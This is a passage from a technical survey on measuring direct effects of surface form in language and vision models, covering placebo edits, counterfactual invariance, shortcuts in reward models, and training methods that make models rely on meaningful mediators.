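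| Context | First term → second term | Output | Output after switching the context | Signed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have some …" | brown sugar → sugar | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| "I have some …" | sugar → brown sugar | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| "I have no …" | brown sugar → sugar | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| "I have no …" | sugar → brown sugar | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The signed changes average to zero, even though switching the context changes every answer. Always switching from "some" to "no" doesn't help, because the first two rows alone also average to zero. The reviewer proposed averaging the absolute changes instead. For a yes-or-no output, this average is the probability that the answer changes, which is 1 here.

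The criticism applies to the paper's formulas but not to its numbers. In a later version of the study, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024) define each effect as the share of predictions that change, and say they calculated it that way. The figures for changing the terms are the same in both versions. BERT changed its prediction in 34.1% of cases where the right answer stayed the same and in 35.0% of cases where it changed. For RoBERTa, the figures were 34.3% and 61.3%. The direct effects are almost identical, but only RoBERTa responded much more when the right answer changed.

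A direct effect can be larger than the corresponding total effect, even without sampling error, when the indirect effect has the opposite sign. For example, a direct effect of 0.30 and an indirect effect of −0.20 give a total effect of 0.10. The reviewer also objected to a result of this kind in the study, saying it should never happen if both effects are properly defined. Rozanova and colleagues attributed the result to sampling the two sets of edits separately.

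Random changes inflate the share of changed answers, because changes in opposite directions add up instead of canceling as they do in a signed average. In the example with ten broken and six fixed problems, the signed effect is a loss of 2.4 points, while 9.8% of the results changed. A model that samples its words at random would show some change even without an edit. Reporting the broken and fixed counts lets readers calculate both measures.

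The "Mean" column in CodeSCM's results ignores the signs of the effects it averages. Inserting dead code lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 1.22 points on HumanEval+ and 4.01 on mMBPP+, didn't change it on the Python part of CoderEval, and raised it by 18.18 points on the Java part. The column gives an average of 5.86 because it counts the gain as a loss. With the right signs, the average is a gain of 3.24 points. Weighting every problem equally, instead of every benchmark, gives a net loss of 8 problems in 653, or about 1.2 points.

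Some values in the column don't follow from the entries. For GPT-4 Turbo's instructions, the column gives 3.64, but the four entries average 1.11, or 2.54 if their signs are ignored. The individual entries are safer to use.

### Trying a second edit

A direct effect that holds for only one edit is little evidence that the model relies on form in general. Gupta and colleagues tested WizardCoder on mMBPP+ with a second set of edits. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost.

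| Part of the prompt | First edit | Loss | Second edit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "DOCSTRING:" in front | 0.50 | "Code Logic:" in front | 1.23 |
| Algorithmic code | Dead code | 2.50 | An unused variable | 3.03 |
| Function name | `func_` in front | 0.50 | A different prefix | 1.73 |
| Examples | Two inequalities | 0.75 | A double negation | 3.23 |

Every loss was larger the second time. The loss for the examples rose from 3 problems to about 13 out of 399, which moved them from second place to first. This increase is hard to attribute to a change in meaning, because the double negation works even for values that have no order, where the inequalities fail.

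In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) describe every text edit as a compound treatment because it changes both the feature of interest and the words that express it. Asking for "the" effect of the feature assumes that every way of making the change has the same effect. If the effects of two edits with the same purpose differ by more than sampling error, that assumption is false. The analyst can then report the range or average of the effects over a stated collection of edits, as Mahmud and colleagues did when they drew their rewriting methods at random from a list.

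### Checking that the meaning survived

Edits that researchers call meaning-preserving often aren't. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) collected 39 such edits for C and C++ code from four earlier publications. A manual check found that 23 of them changed what the code meant.

Running tests can catch many of these failures in code. For ordinary text, annotators can compare a random sample of originals and edited versions without knowing how the model responded. If they find no change in meaning in 100 pairs, the true failure rate is probably below 3%, because at 3% a sample with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). In the review example, each failed edit adds 0.45 to the measured change, so a 3% failure rate would raise the direct effect from 0.30 to only about 0.314. If annotators do find failures, the analyst can recalculate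 the effect without those pairs. A large drop would mean that much of the effect was mediated signal.

Annotators are expensive, so some studies automate the check. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test whether text classifiers rely on surface features such as the word "never". They write each feature as a small program that returns true or false for any text. GPT-4o edits a text to remove the feature, and the program confirms that the feature is gone. Qwen3-32B then judges whether the edit kept the meaning, and rejected edits go back to GPT-4o with feedback. The program's check is exact, but Qwen can misjudge meaning, so people should still inspect a sample of the edits.

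### Placebo edits

An edit that preserves meaning can change the model's output for reasons that have little to do with the feature under study. To check for this, an analyst can make a placebo edit, which changes a similar amount of text but leaves that feature alone.

In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 answered 919 medical questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions and was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is not good evidence of gender bias on its own.

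A placebo edit has to be about as large as the edit being tested, because paraphrasing more of a text can change more answers. When Llama-3.1-8B judged whether patients could manage their condition at home, it changed 6% of its answers with 5% of the tokens paraphrased and 14% with 60% paraphrased. Yang and colleagues therefore had a language model write paraphrases that changed about the same share of tokens as the edit being tested.

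They used these placebos and two Llama models to re-examine an earlier study of 100 patient descriptions. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, added expressions of uncertainty, or added colourful language such as exclamations and "really". Only 5 of 120 tests found an effect significantly larger than the placebo's, all for colourful language in the smaller model. Rerunning the unedited prompts would have been too weak a control. Measured against reruns, 14 of 24 comparisons showed an effect, but 12 of those effects were not distinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase.

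A test this strict could miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues also checked the test. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's, far more than a paraphrase did. A network with random weights cannot provide this kind of check. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no excess over the placebo, and the fifth was borderline (p = 0.046).

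The method can also detect small effects if the measure is fine enough. In biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person's gender altered Qwen3-32B's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but changing a biography to female lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The model was usually so confident that a shift of this size rarely changed its answer. The earlier null results came from only 100 patient descriptions, so effects of a similar size could have gone undetected there.

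The right placebo depends on the question being studied. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) uses neutral swaps such as "said" for "stated", "Monday" for "Tuesday" and "two" for "three". The last two should not change how a model classifies an event, but they change the meaning of the text, so they would not suit a study of form alone. If the study is about form in general, the response to a paraphrase is itself a direct effect and should not be subtracted as noise. The 14.1% in the medical test suggests that DeepSeek-R1 was sensitive to wording, provided that the paraphrases kept the meaning and that rerunning the same prompts would have changed fewer answers.

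Printing each equality twice would be a suitable placebo for CodeSCM's split examples. This also doubles the number of assertions but introduces no inequalities. If WizardCoder lost another 20 problems on HumanEval+, the extra length or repetition would explain the loss.

### Brittleness or a learned correlation

Gupta and colleagues interpret the direct effects in CodeSCM as spurious correlations that the models learned in training. But a model may also handle a prompt badly just because it has seen little similar text. This brittleness does not require the training data to associate, say, dead code with faulty programs. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) makes the same distinction for systems that detect fake speech. Changed conditions can make almost any model perform worse, even one that has learned the right features.

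An experimenter can separate the two explanations by planting a feature in the training data, such as a row of asterisks at the end of some product reviews. The experimenter trains several copies of a model on the same reviews, varying only which reviews have the asterisks, and then adds asterisks to new reviews to see how each copy responds.

| Asterisks in the training reviews | Expected effect if the cause is brittleness | Expected effect if the cause is a learned correlation |
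|---|---|---|
| None | Disrupts answers | Little or none |
| Equally common in praise and complaints | Little or none | Little or none |
| Mostly in praise | Little or none | Pushes answers towards "favourable" |
| Mostly in complaints | Little or none | Pushes answers towards "unfavourable" |

The second row is the important control, because that copy has seen many asterisks but could not learn anything about the label from them. Both causes can operate at once, in which case the first row would show disruption and the last two would show a push. The last two rows should also include several strengths of correlation, because an experiment with only weak correlations could miss a switch to the shortcut. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyses a simple learner with two features and finds that, when the data are noisy, the learner switches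 to the shortcut only once the training correlation passes a threshold.

Han and colleagues came close to this design in their test on toxic comments. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted features in 10% or 90% of the training data for Llama models. In one case, the feature was an irrelevant date in the correct answers. Across 162 trained models, accuracy was often lower at 90%, but in some settings it held steady or rose. The researchers measured accuracy on a wider range of questions, not how the models responded when the feature was added or removed, so a drop could mean that a model had learned the shortcut or just that it had learned less about the task.

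The direction of a model's errors can help show whether it relies on a spurious feature. For *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) selected chest X-rays so that every enlarged heart was shown in one view and every normal heart in another. Their model was 97.9% accurate on images that kept this pattern and about 40% accurate when the views were swapped. If the two classes were equally common, confusion alone should not have pushed accuracy below 50%, so the model had probably learned to use the view. A model that used only the view would have scored close to zero, so the heart itself probably still influenced this model's predictions.

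The clearest evidence comes from retraining a language model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studies words, such as "okay", that improve a model's reasoning when they appear at the start of its response. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of Olmo-3-7B's training data and retrained the model. When responses began with "Chicken", the retrained model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems was 60.6%, compared with 2.2% for the model trained without the replacement. The cue and the test problems were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the training data. This cue helps the model, but the same method would work for a misleading shortcut.

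The old cue, "okay", still worked after the replacement, perhaps because it had already improved accuracy before this stage of training. An effect that survives removing a correlation from one stage of training may therefore still have been learned in another stage.

Most outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model, so they have to rely on the pattern of its responses. Ravuru and Srivastava count a feature as a shortcut only if removing it lowers the probability of the label associated with it in the training data. General brittleness would not be expected to favour that label. Nine of ten features passed this test in BERT and six in RoBERTa, although both models were trained on the same sentence pairs, so a correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it. Shaib and colleagues look for a model that stays accurate when they edit prompts within a subject area but fails when the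 same sentence pattern appears in another area. A brittle model should also have trouble with edits within the subject area. However, they could confirm training on the relevant datasets for only one of the models they tested.

WizardCoder's weights are public, so an experimenter could train one copy on coding problems with split examples and another on the same problems with ordinary examples. If only the first copy stopped losing accuracy when new examples were split, unfamiliarity with split examples would be the more likely cause of the original loss.

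## What a direct effect predicts under distribution shift

How much a model's reliance on a spurious feature hurts its performance on new data depends on both the model and the data. A linear model shows how the two combine.

### The margin relation

Suppose a model judges reviews from two features, each +1 or −1. One is its reading of the meaning, r, and the other is the form, s. The label y is also +1 or −1, and both values of every variable are equally common. The model's score is

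f = aʳr + aˢs,

where aʳ and aˢ are fixed weights, and it answers "favourable" if the score is positive. The margin y·f is positive when the answer is right. Its average is

E[yf] = aʳE[yr] + aˢE[ys].

Here E[ys] is the correlation between form and label. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they always disagree. If this correlation changes from ρ to ρ′ and the meaning remains as informative as before, then

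change in expected margin = aˢ(ρ′ − ρ).

The direct effect is 2aˢ, the amount the score rises when the form switches from −1 to +1 and the meaning stays fixed. So the expected margin changes by half the direct effect times the change in correlation.

Suppose a model interprets the meaning correctly in 80% of reviews, and gives meaning a weight of 0.5 and form a weight of 1. Its answer then always follows the form, because the meaning cannot outweigh it.

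| Reviews whose form matches the label | Correlation | Expected margin | Model's accuracy | Accuracy from meaning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 95% | 80% |
| 90% (training data) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.3 | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | −0.8 | −0.5 | 10% | 80% |

The direct effect is 2 in every row. It does no harm if the correlation stays the same, and it helps if the correlation strengthens. If the correlation weakens, the model still does at least as well as one that uses only the meaning, as long as at least 80% of reviews match. Some benchmarks, such as VQA-CP, use test sets where the correlation changes a lot, so they show how much a shortcut can hurt performance but not how much it usually does.

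The expected margin can fall without any loss of accuracy. With the weights swapped, to 1 for meaning and 0.5 for form, the model always answers according to the meaning and is 80% accurate in every row. The form still has a direct effect of 1, so the expected margin still falls from 1.0 to 0.2 between the 90% row and the 10% row, and the model becomes less confident in its right answers.

The relation needs adjusting for most real models. In a non-linear model, the effect of form varies across texts, so the analyst has to average it over the kinds of text in the new data. The meaning can also become more or less predictive of the label, which adds a second term, aʳ times the change in E[yr].

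Finding ρ′ also requires labelled examples from the new setting, which an analyst could use to measure the model's accuracy directly. The relation is more useful before those examples exist, when it can help an analyst work out which changes in the data would be dangerous.

### Counterfactual invariance

If the weight on the form is zero, no change in its correlation with the label can affect the model. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, extend this idea to predictors of any kind. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z when changing Z alone never changes its output, so that

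f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for every text and every pair of values z and z′. If Z affects only the form of a text, this means that the direct effect of form is zero for each text, and not merely zero on average.

Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check this equation on them. Veitch and colleagues instead derive conditions that every invariant predictor must satisfy in the observed data. The right condition depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

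#### When the label causes the text

A film reviewer usually decides on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it, so the label causes the text. Let Z be the film's genre, and suppose that 70% of the comedies in a collection have high ratings but only 30% of the horror films do. Even a perfect predictor will give comedies higher ratings on average. Requiring the same average for both genres would force it to make mistakes. The appropriate condition is

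f(X) ⊥ Z | Y,

which means that among films with the same true rating, the predictions are unrelated to genre.

#### When the text causes the label

Readers vote on a review's helpfulness after reading it, so here the text causes the label. Let Z be the review's sentiment. Suppose that a review gets one helpful vote if it is detailed and one more if it is about a book, because book buyers vote generously. Suppose that all the book reviews are positive, all the others are negative, and detail is equally common in both groups.

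Among reviews with exactly one vote, the positive ones lack detail and the negative ones have it. A predictor that looks only at detail ignores sentiment, as it should, but it treats these two groups differently. The condition used for film ratings would rule it out. The condition that suits this case is

f(X) ⊥ Z,

so the predictions must have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews as a whole.

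In this example, product type is a confounder that affects both sentiment and votes. The association could also come from how someone selected reviews for the dataset. In that case, the film-rating condition applies again, provided the parts of the text affected by sentiment give no extra information about helpfulness. An analyst therefore needs to know how the data came about before choosing a condition.

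#### Experiments with the two conditions

Veitch and colleagues trained the 2018 language model BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one task, the model predicted from a product review whether the product was tagged as clothing. The product determines what the reviewer writes, so the label causes the text. The researchers then replaced positive adjectives in the reviews with negative ones, and vice versa. Models trained with the penalty that matched this causal direction changed their predictions less than models trained without a penalty, while models trained with the other penalty changed theirs more.

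The distribution shift came from changing how often sentiment and label agreed, which was 30% of the time in training and as much as 80% in testing. Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply as the rate rose, and on the helpfulness task it was below chance at 80%. The matching penalty made the models more robust, but it slightly lowered their accuracy on data like the training data, where the correlation was useful.

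Satisfying a condition does not guarantee invariance, because the condition concerns the distribution of predictions, and changes in the predictions for individual texts can cancel out. In these experiments, enforcing the right condition still reduced sensitivity to edits, which is some evidence that this limitation is tolerable in practice.

#### What invariance guarantees

Suppose the new data have the same causal structure and mix of labels as the training data, and differ only in the non-causal association between Z and the label. Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the training data also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor on the new data. If the text causes the label, the proof needs further assumptions, such as that the effects of a confounder and the text on the label are additive.

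The guarantee covers only comparisons among invariant predictors, so a predictor that is not invariant may still perform better on every distribution. Suppose reviewers use the word "hilarious" only for films that are both good and comedies. Genre affects whether the word appears, so an invariant predictor must ignore the word. But any film called "hilarious" is good, whatever the mix of genres.

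Veitch and colleagues use a logical version of this case to prove that the best invariant predictor does not, in general, have the best worst-case performance. It does if the conditions for their main guarantee hold, the parts of the text that Z affects add nothing useful about the label, and every value of Z can occur with more than one label. Otherwise, removing a direct effect can discard a reliable clue.

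### Direct-Effect Risk Minimization

Li and colleagues, who proposed Direct-Effect Risk Minimization, keep the direct path from an animal's class to its photograph and remove the path through the background, because the background's association with the class varies between domains (sources or settings of data). This agrees with the margin relation, in which the harm comes from whichever association changes, whether the analyst calls it direct or indirect.

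#### Finding the background without labels for it

The dataset does not label the background, so the method first has to recover it. It trains a network to predict which training domain each image came from, given the image's class. If cows stand on grass more often in one domain than in another, the grass helps to identify the domain, whereas the shape of a cow does not. The network's internal summary of the image therefore comes to represent the background.

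In the second stage, the method pairs each image with one that has a similar summary but a different class, such as a cow on grass with a camel on grass. Training on these pairs weakens the association between background and class. The researchers balance the validation data in the same way, because ordinary validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, and models that use it tend to score better on them.

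The first stage works only if the association differs between the training domains. If cows stood on grass equally often in all of them, grass would not help identify the domain.

#### Results

In the tests below, the researchers trained on two domains and tested on a third. In Colored MNIST, colour is again the misleading feature, and a model that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. In the CelebA task, the model has to tell whether a person has a beard, and the misleading feature is a hat. The column headings give the association in the test domain.

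| | 90% domain | 80% domain | Reversed 90% domain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Colored MNIST** | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 71.7% | 72.9% | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Balanced validation | 71.5% | 72.5% | 30.7% | 58.2% |
| Balanced training and validation | 71.4% | 72.4% | 69.7% | 71.2% |
| **CelebA** | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 67.3% | 71.8% | 16.8% | 52.0% |
| Balanced validation | 68.3% | 71.6% | 37.4% | 59.1% |
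| Balanced training and validation | 68.1% | 69.3% | 61.0% | 66.1% |

Ordinary training failed only when the reversed domain was held out for testing. In the other two columns, the reversed domain was part of the training data, where it roughly cancelled the association from the other training domain. Colour was then little help in predicting the label, so the model learned the shape. On Colored MNIST, the failing score matches what a model would get by following colour alone, since colour agrees with the label in only 10% of the reversed domain.

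Using balanced validation data to choose between models tripled accuracy on the reversed Colored MNIST domain without changing the training data. Some of the failure therefore came from the researchers' usual way of choosing a model.

The method made little difference when the style of the images changed but no correlation reversed. On PACS, which shows the same objects in photographs, cartoons, paintings and sketches, accuracy was 85.5% with ordinary training and 84.8% with the method. Li and colleagues report that the method raised average accuracy over seven datasets from 66.6% to 69.5%. But without Colored MNIST, the averages are 69.1% and 69.2%.

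They also fitted simple classifiers to the features of large pretrained image models from around 2021 and 2022. With the largest CLIP model they tested, the classifier scored 98.4% on PACS but 52.5% on Colored MNIST. Better features helped with the change of style, but the classifier still learned to use colour because colour predicted the training labels. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) notes that methods built for distribution shift have not consistently beaten ordinary training in fair comparisons. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that one reason is that methods aimed at changing correlations help little with other kinds of shift.

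#### The worst-case claim

The version of the paper Li and colleagues published in 2024 states that models that learn direct effects minimise the worst-case risk across domains whose correlations differ. The theorem in their preprint proves something weaker. It gives an upper limit on the error in a new domain:

error ≤ average error on balanced training data + sampling term + ε + λ.

The term λ is the lowest combined error that a single model can have on the balanced training data and the new domain. The term ε is twice the largest difference that any available classifier can produce between the share of images it assigns to one class in a training domain and the share it assigns to that class in the new domain.

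For Colored MNIST, ε is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing. Shape matches the label in 75% of images. If colour matches it in 90%, then colour and shape agree in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of images. In the reversed domain they agree in 30%. If the network can detect this agreement, ε is at least 2 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.8. The best error on balanced data is about 0.25, so the theorem's upper limit on the error rate exceeds 1, which every model satisfies. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

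### Text-only shortcuts in reward models

The researchers chose the correlations in the datasets for those experiments. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies shortcuts that arose on their own in multimodal reward models. These models take an image, a question and an answer, and score the answer. Developers use the scores to train other models or to choose the best of several answers, so if wording can distort the scores, it will also distort that training or selection.

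The researchers used three datasets of answer pairs, with one answer in each pair marked as better. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V judged the answers. In RLHF-V, people corrected errors in a model's answers. POVID pairs good answers with versions that contain inserted false details. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from InternVL2-8B, and tested each model on all three, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy averaged 91.4% in the three tests where the training and test data came from the same dataset, and 68.1% in the six tests on shifted data, where they came from different datasets.

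#### Removing the images

To test how accurate a model could be using only text, they trained a second set of models without images. On data from the same source as their training data, these models scored 85.4%, 99.5% and 85.5% on VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, compared with 87.1%, 100.0% and 87.0% for the models trained with images. The text-only models were not as accurate on the other datasets, so much of what these models had learned was specific to one source.

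A text-only model shows that a shortcut is available, but an ordinary model might not use it. The researchers therefore also tested the ordinary models with the images removed. On familiar data, accuracy fell by only 2.8 points on average, so the text had a large effect even without the images.

Such shortcuts may come from how the training data was built. In POVID, the false details inserted into the bad answers often had nothing to do with the question, so a model could learn to mark down irrelevant description without checking the picture. A model could also use length. The better answer was the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V's, so a preference for short answers would help on POVID and hurt on RLHF-V. But the text-only models remained accurate on familiar data when the researchers balanced the lengths, so length explains only a small part of their success.

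#### Failures that follow the shortcut

The researchers then used each text-only model to divide the shifted test data into pairs it got right and pairs it got wrong. The ordinary models were less accurate on the pairs that the text-only models got wrong, by 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six shifted tests and 39.5 points on average.

Some of this gap may arise because certain pairs are hard for any model, and because each text-only model had the same starting weights and training examples as its ordinary counterpart. One control would be to divide the pairs using a text-only model trained on a different dataset. If the gap were just as large, general difficulty would explain it better than a shared shortcut.

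Changing the training provides stronger evidence. Li, Wen and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a text-only model side by side and weighted each example in the ordinary model's loss by

weight = Lᵗ / (L + Lᵗ),

where L is the ordinary model's loss on the example and Lᵗ is the text-only model's. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.9, the weight is 0.9. If they are the other way round, it is 0.1. Examples that text alone cannot solve therefore count for more.

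Average accuracy on the six shifted tests rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The gap between the two groups of pairs also shrank in all six tests. These results support the view that the text shortcut caused many of the original failures, although changing the weights may have helped in other ways too.

The failures also mattered when the researchers used the reward models to choose answers. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended questions about images, the answers scored 73.3 without selection. The score fell to 69.6 when the ordinary model trained on POVID picked the answers, and was 73.8 when the reweighted model did.

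### Shortcuts in the meaning itself

A model that does not rely on form can still fail if meaning stops being a good guide to the label. *SCISSOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a shopping site where every review of food is positive. A model trained on these reviews may treat food as a sign of praise and misclassify a complaint about ice cream. The food topic is part of the review's meaning, so rewording the review would not remove it.

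Whether the topic's effect counts as direct depends on how the mediator is defined. If the mediator is everything the review means, the effect passes through it and looks like legitimate signal, but if the mediator is only the reviewer's opinion, the effect bypasses it. An analyst who defines the mediator broadly could find no direct effect of form and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't rely on shortcuts.

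Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci locate the problem in the model's embeddings, where texts with similar content lie close together. They argue that when most examples in one region have the same label, a classifier will tend to give that label to the whole region, including the few examples that should have another. Their argument relies on the classifier's output changing little over short distances. They expect the problem to be smaller in larger models because these models can draw finer distinctions.

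Their method groups the embeddings into clusters and finds those in which one label dominates. It then trains a small network to move examples with the same label closer together if they come from different clusters, and to move examples from the same cluster further apart. A positive food review should end up nearer to a positive furniture review than to other food reviews.

*SCISSOR* reports F1 gains over several other methods: 7.3 points on Yelp reviews, 7.7 on chest X-rays, 5.3 on GYAFC (a collection of formal and informal sentences), and 1 on images of letters. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The gains suggest that unbalanced clusters can mislead a classifier. They are weaker evidence that meaning is responsible, because embeddings also reflect form. For example, X-rays may cluster by scanner and sentences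 by style.

### Treating each factor separately

Removing everything that varies between settings is too crude if form can be a reliable clue and meaning an unreliable one. In *Beyond Invariance*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue for splitting a model's internal representation into parts, called factors, and treating each one separately. Their method, FaShift, does this for video, sound and text, and compares environments, such as different speakers, to set how much of each factor to keep.

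For each factor, the method takes an example from one environment and finds examples in another that are similar in every other factor. It replaces the factor's value with the average from those matches and records Δ, the change in the model's prediction. This is close to a controlled direct effect, since all the other factors stay fixed. The method repeats this for different pairs of environments and calculates the variability V, the standard deviation of Δ divided by its mean.

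| Effect on the prediction (Δ) | Variability (V) | Treatment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Any | Suppress | 0 |
| Large | Small | Preserve | 1 |
| Large | Large | Attenuate | Between 0 and 1 |

When a factor is attenuated, its weight is approximately Δ / (Δ + λS). The score S combines V with a measure of how unstable the factor's interactions with other factors are, and λ sets the penalty's strength. If the rescaled values are Δ = 0.6 and S = 0.9, and λ = 1, the weight is 0.4.

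The margin relation points to a weakness in this rule. The harm from a shift depends on how a factor's correlation with the label changes, but neither Δ nor V uses the label. Suppose colour always matches a digit's class in the larger of two environments and never does in the smaller one. The model may learn to use colour because most of its data come from the larger environment. Replacing an image's colour with the colour of its match then changes the prediction by the same amount in both directions, so V is zero. The rule therefore preserves colour in full, even though colour's correlation with the label reverses between the environments.

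Hu and colleagues tested the method on three collections of videos in which people express positive or negative opinions. The table compares it with DLF, the strongest competitor for which they give results on shifted data.

| | FaShift, familiar data | FaShift, shifted data | DLF, familiar data | DLF, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSI | 90.9% | 81.2% | 88.7% | 79.7% |
| MOSEI | 88.2% | 78.5% | 87.5% | 76.8% |
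| CH-SIMS | 83.3% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 71.2% |

FaShift was more accurate than DLF in every comparison, but it lost slightly more accuracy under shift on MOSI and CH-SIMS. Its loss was smaller only on MOSEI, at 9.7 points compared with 10.7 for DLF. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from better prediction in general. The comparison also has no shifted results for CmIR, a recent invariance-based method, so it does not show whether selective treatment works better than invariance under shift.

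### Direct effects as forecasts

None of these studies tested whether direct effects can forecast a model's loss of accuracy. Such a test would measure direct effects on the original data, predict each model's loss, and then check the predictions on new data. Li, Wen and colleagues calculated their 39.5-point gap from the shifted test data and its labels, so the gap helps explain failures that had already happened. Han and colleagues found that their measure of reliance on meaning moved together with accuracy on toxic comments that broke the training pattern, but they also compared the two after the fact.

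The reward-model results allow a rough check. The accuracy a model loses when images are removed from familiar data can be measured before any shift. A small loss means the model could reach most of its answers from the text.

| Training data | Accuracy on familiar data | Same, without images | Loss | Average accuracy on the other two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 82.5% | 4.6 points | 79.3% |
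| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 84.3% | 2.7 points | 71.3% |
| POVID | 100.0% | 98.8% | 1.2 points | 53.9% |

The models that depended least on the images did worst on new data. Accuracy on familiar data was a poor guide to this ranking, since it was nearly identical for the first two models and highest for the one that did worst. The amount of training data does not explain the ranking. When Li, Wen and colleagues cut VLFeedback from about 79,000 instructions to 3,000, fewer than in either of the other datasets, average accuracy on shifted data fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

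Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and a random ranking would match this one a sixth of the time. The difference in loss between VLFeedback and RLHF-V is also small enough to be due to chance, since the RLHF-V test set has only 400 instructions. Even a perfect ranking would not let a developer predict how many points a model will lose.

The margin relation suggests that multiplying each direct effect by the expected change in that feature's correlation with the label would give a better forecast. Developers can often estimate this change for a known feature from older data, for instance by comparing hospitals or years. A fair test would measure, across many models and several shifts, whether this product predicts the loss of accuracy better than the direct effect alone or the model's accuracy on data from the training distribution.

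## Training a model to rely on the mediator

Analysts can subtract an unwanted direct effect from a model's predictions when they use it, as counterfactual VQA does, or they can train the model to rely less on the shortcut. Because the shortcut helps to predict the labels, this training requires something besides labels, such as recorded values of the mediator or of the misleading feature, or a way to guess which parts of an input carry its meaning.

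### Learning from recorded mediators

In *Teaching Invariance Using Privileged Mediation Information*, Zapzalka and Makar (2026) consider tasks where the mediator is available during training but is too expensive to collect afterwards. For example, a hospital might pay specialists to measure the gap between the bones in a few thousand knee X-rays, but not in every new one. Researchers call data that is available only during training privileged information.

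A 2024 workshop version by Zapzalka and Makar gives the causal graph. Osteoarthritis (Y) narrows the joint (M), and the narrowing shows in the X-ray (X), so the path is Y → M → X. The X-ray also contains features V, such as a metal marker beside the knee, that correlate with the diagnosis in the training data but are not caused by it. They assume that the disease affects the image only through M.

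A mediator bottleneck model consists of two networks. The first, g, predicts the mediator from the input, and the second, h, predicts the label from the mediator alone. Developers can train such networks separately, or together by minimising

L(h(g(x)), y) + w · L(g(x), m),

where L measures the error of a prediction and w is a weight. The drawback is that both networks, which may be large, have to run every time someone uses the model.

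TIPMI, named after the initials of the paper's title, needs only one network in use. First, a teacher t learns to predict the label from the mediator. Then a student f learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions from the ordinary input, by minimising the average of

(f(x) − t(m))².

Training one network on another's outputs in this way is called distillation. The student gets the same target for two knees with equally narrow joints, whether or not there is a marker in either image.

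A teacher that memorised the diagnoses would pass them on to the student, along with their association with the marker. Zapzalka and Makar therefore use cross-fitting. They split the data into parts and produce the targets for each part with a teacher trained on the others.

#### What the theory promises

Zapzalka and Makar prove that the ideal student is counterfactually invariant to everything in V, including features nobody has identified. The 2026 paper states the guarantee more narrowly, as invariance to "an unknown shortcut". TIPMI does not require labels for the misleading feature or training examples in which that feature fails to match the label, whereas the penalties that Veitch and colleagues tested require both.

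However, the proof assumes that the input reveals the mediator exactly. Suppose half of all knees are arthritic, and the joint is narrow in 80% of arthritic knees and 20% of healthy ones. In the training data, the marker appears in images of 95% of arthritic knees and 5% of healthy ones. In blurred images, the joint's apparent width is wrong 10% of the time, at random. The table shows the probability of arthritis that the best possible models would give when the joint looks narrow.

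| | Marker | No marker | Direct effect of the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images, ordinary training | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Clear images, TIPMI student | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Blurred images, ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Blurred images, TIPMI student | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.14 |

When the images are blurred, the marker helps the student guess how narrow the joint really is, and so what the teacher will predict. The student therefore still learns some of the shortcut, but much less than with ordinary training.

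A second claim is that learning from the mediator takes fewer examples. For linear classifiers, Zapzalka and Makar compare the TIPMI teacher with one that learns from the ordinary input. They bound each teacher's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels:

ordinary teacher ≤ A√(B₁² + B₂²)/√n, TIPMI teacher ≤ A·B₁/√n.

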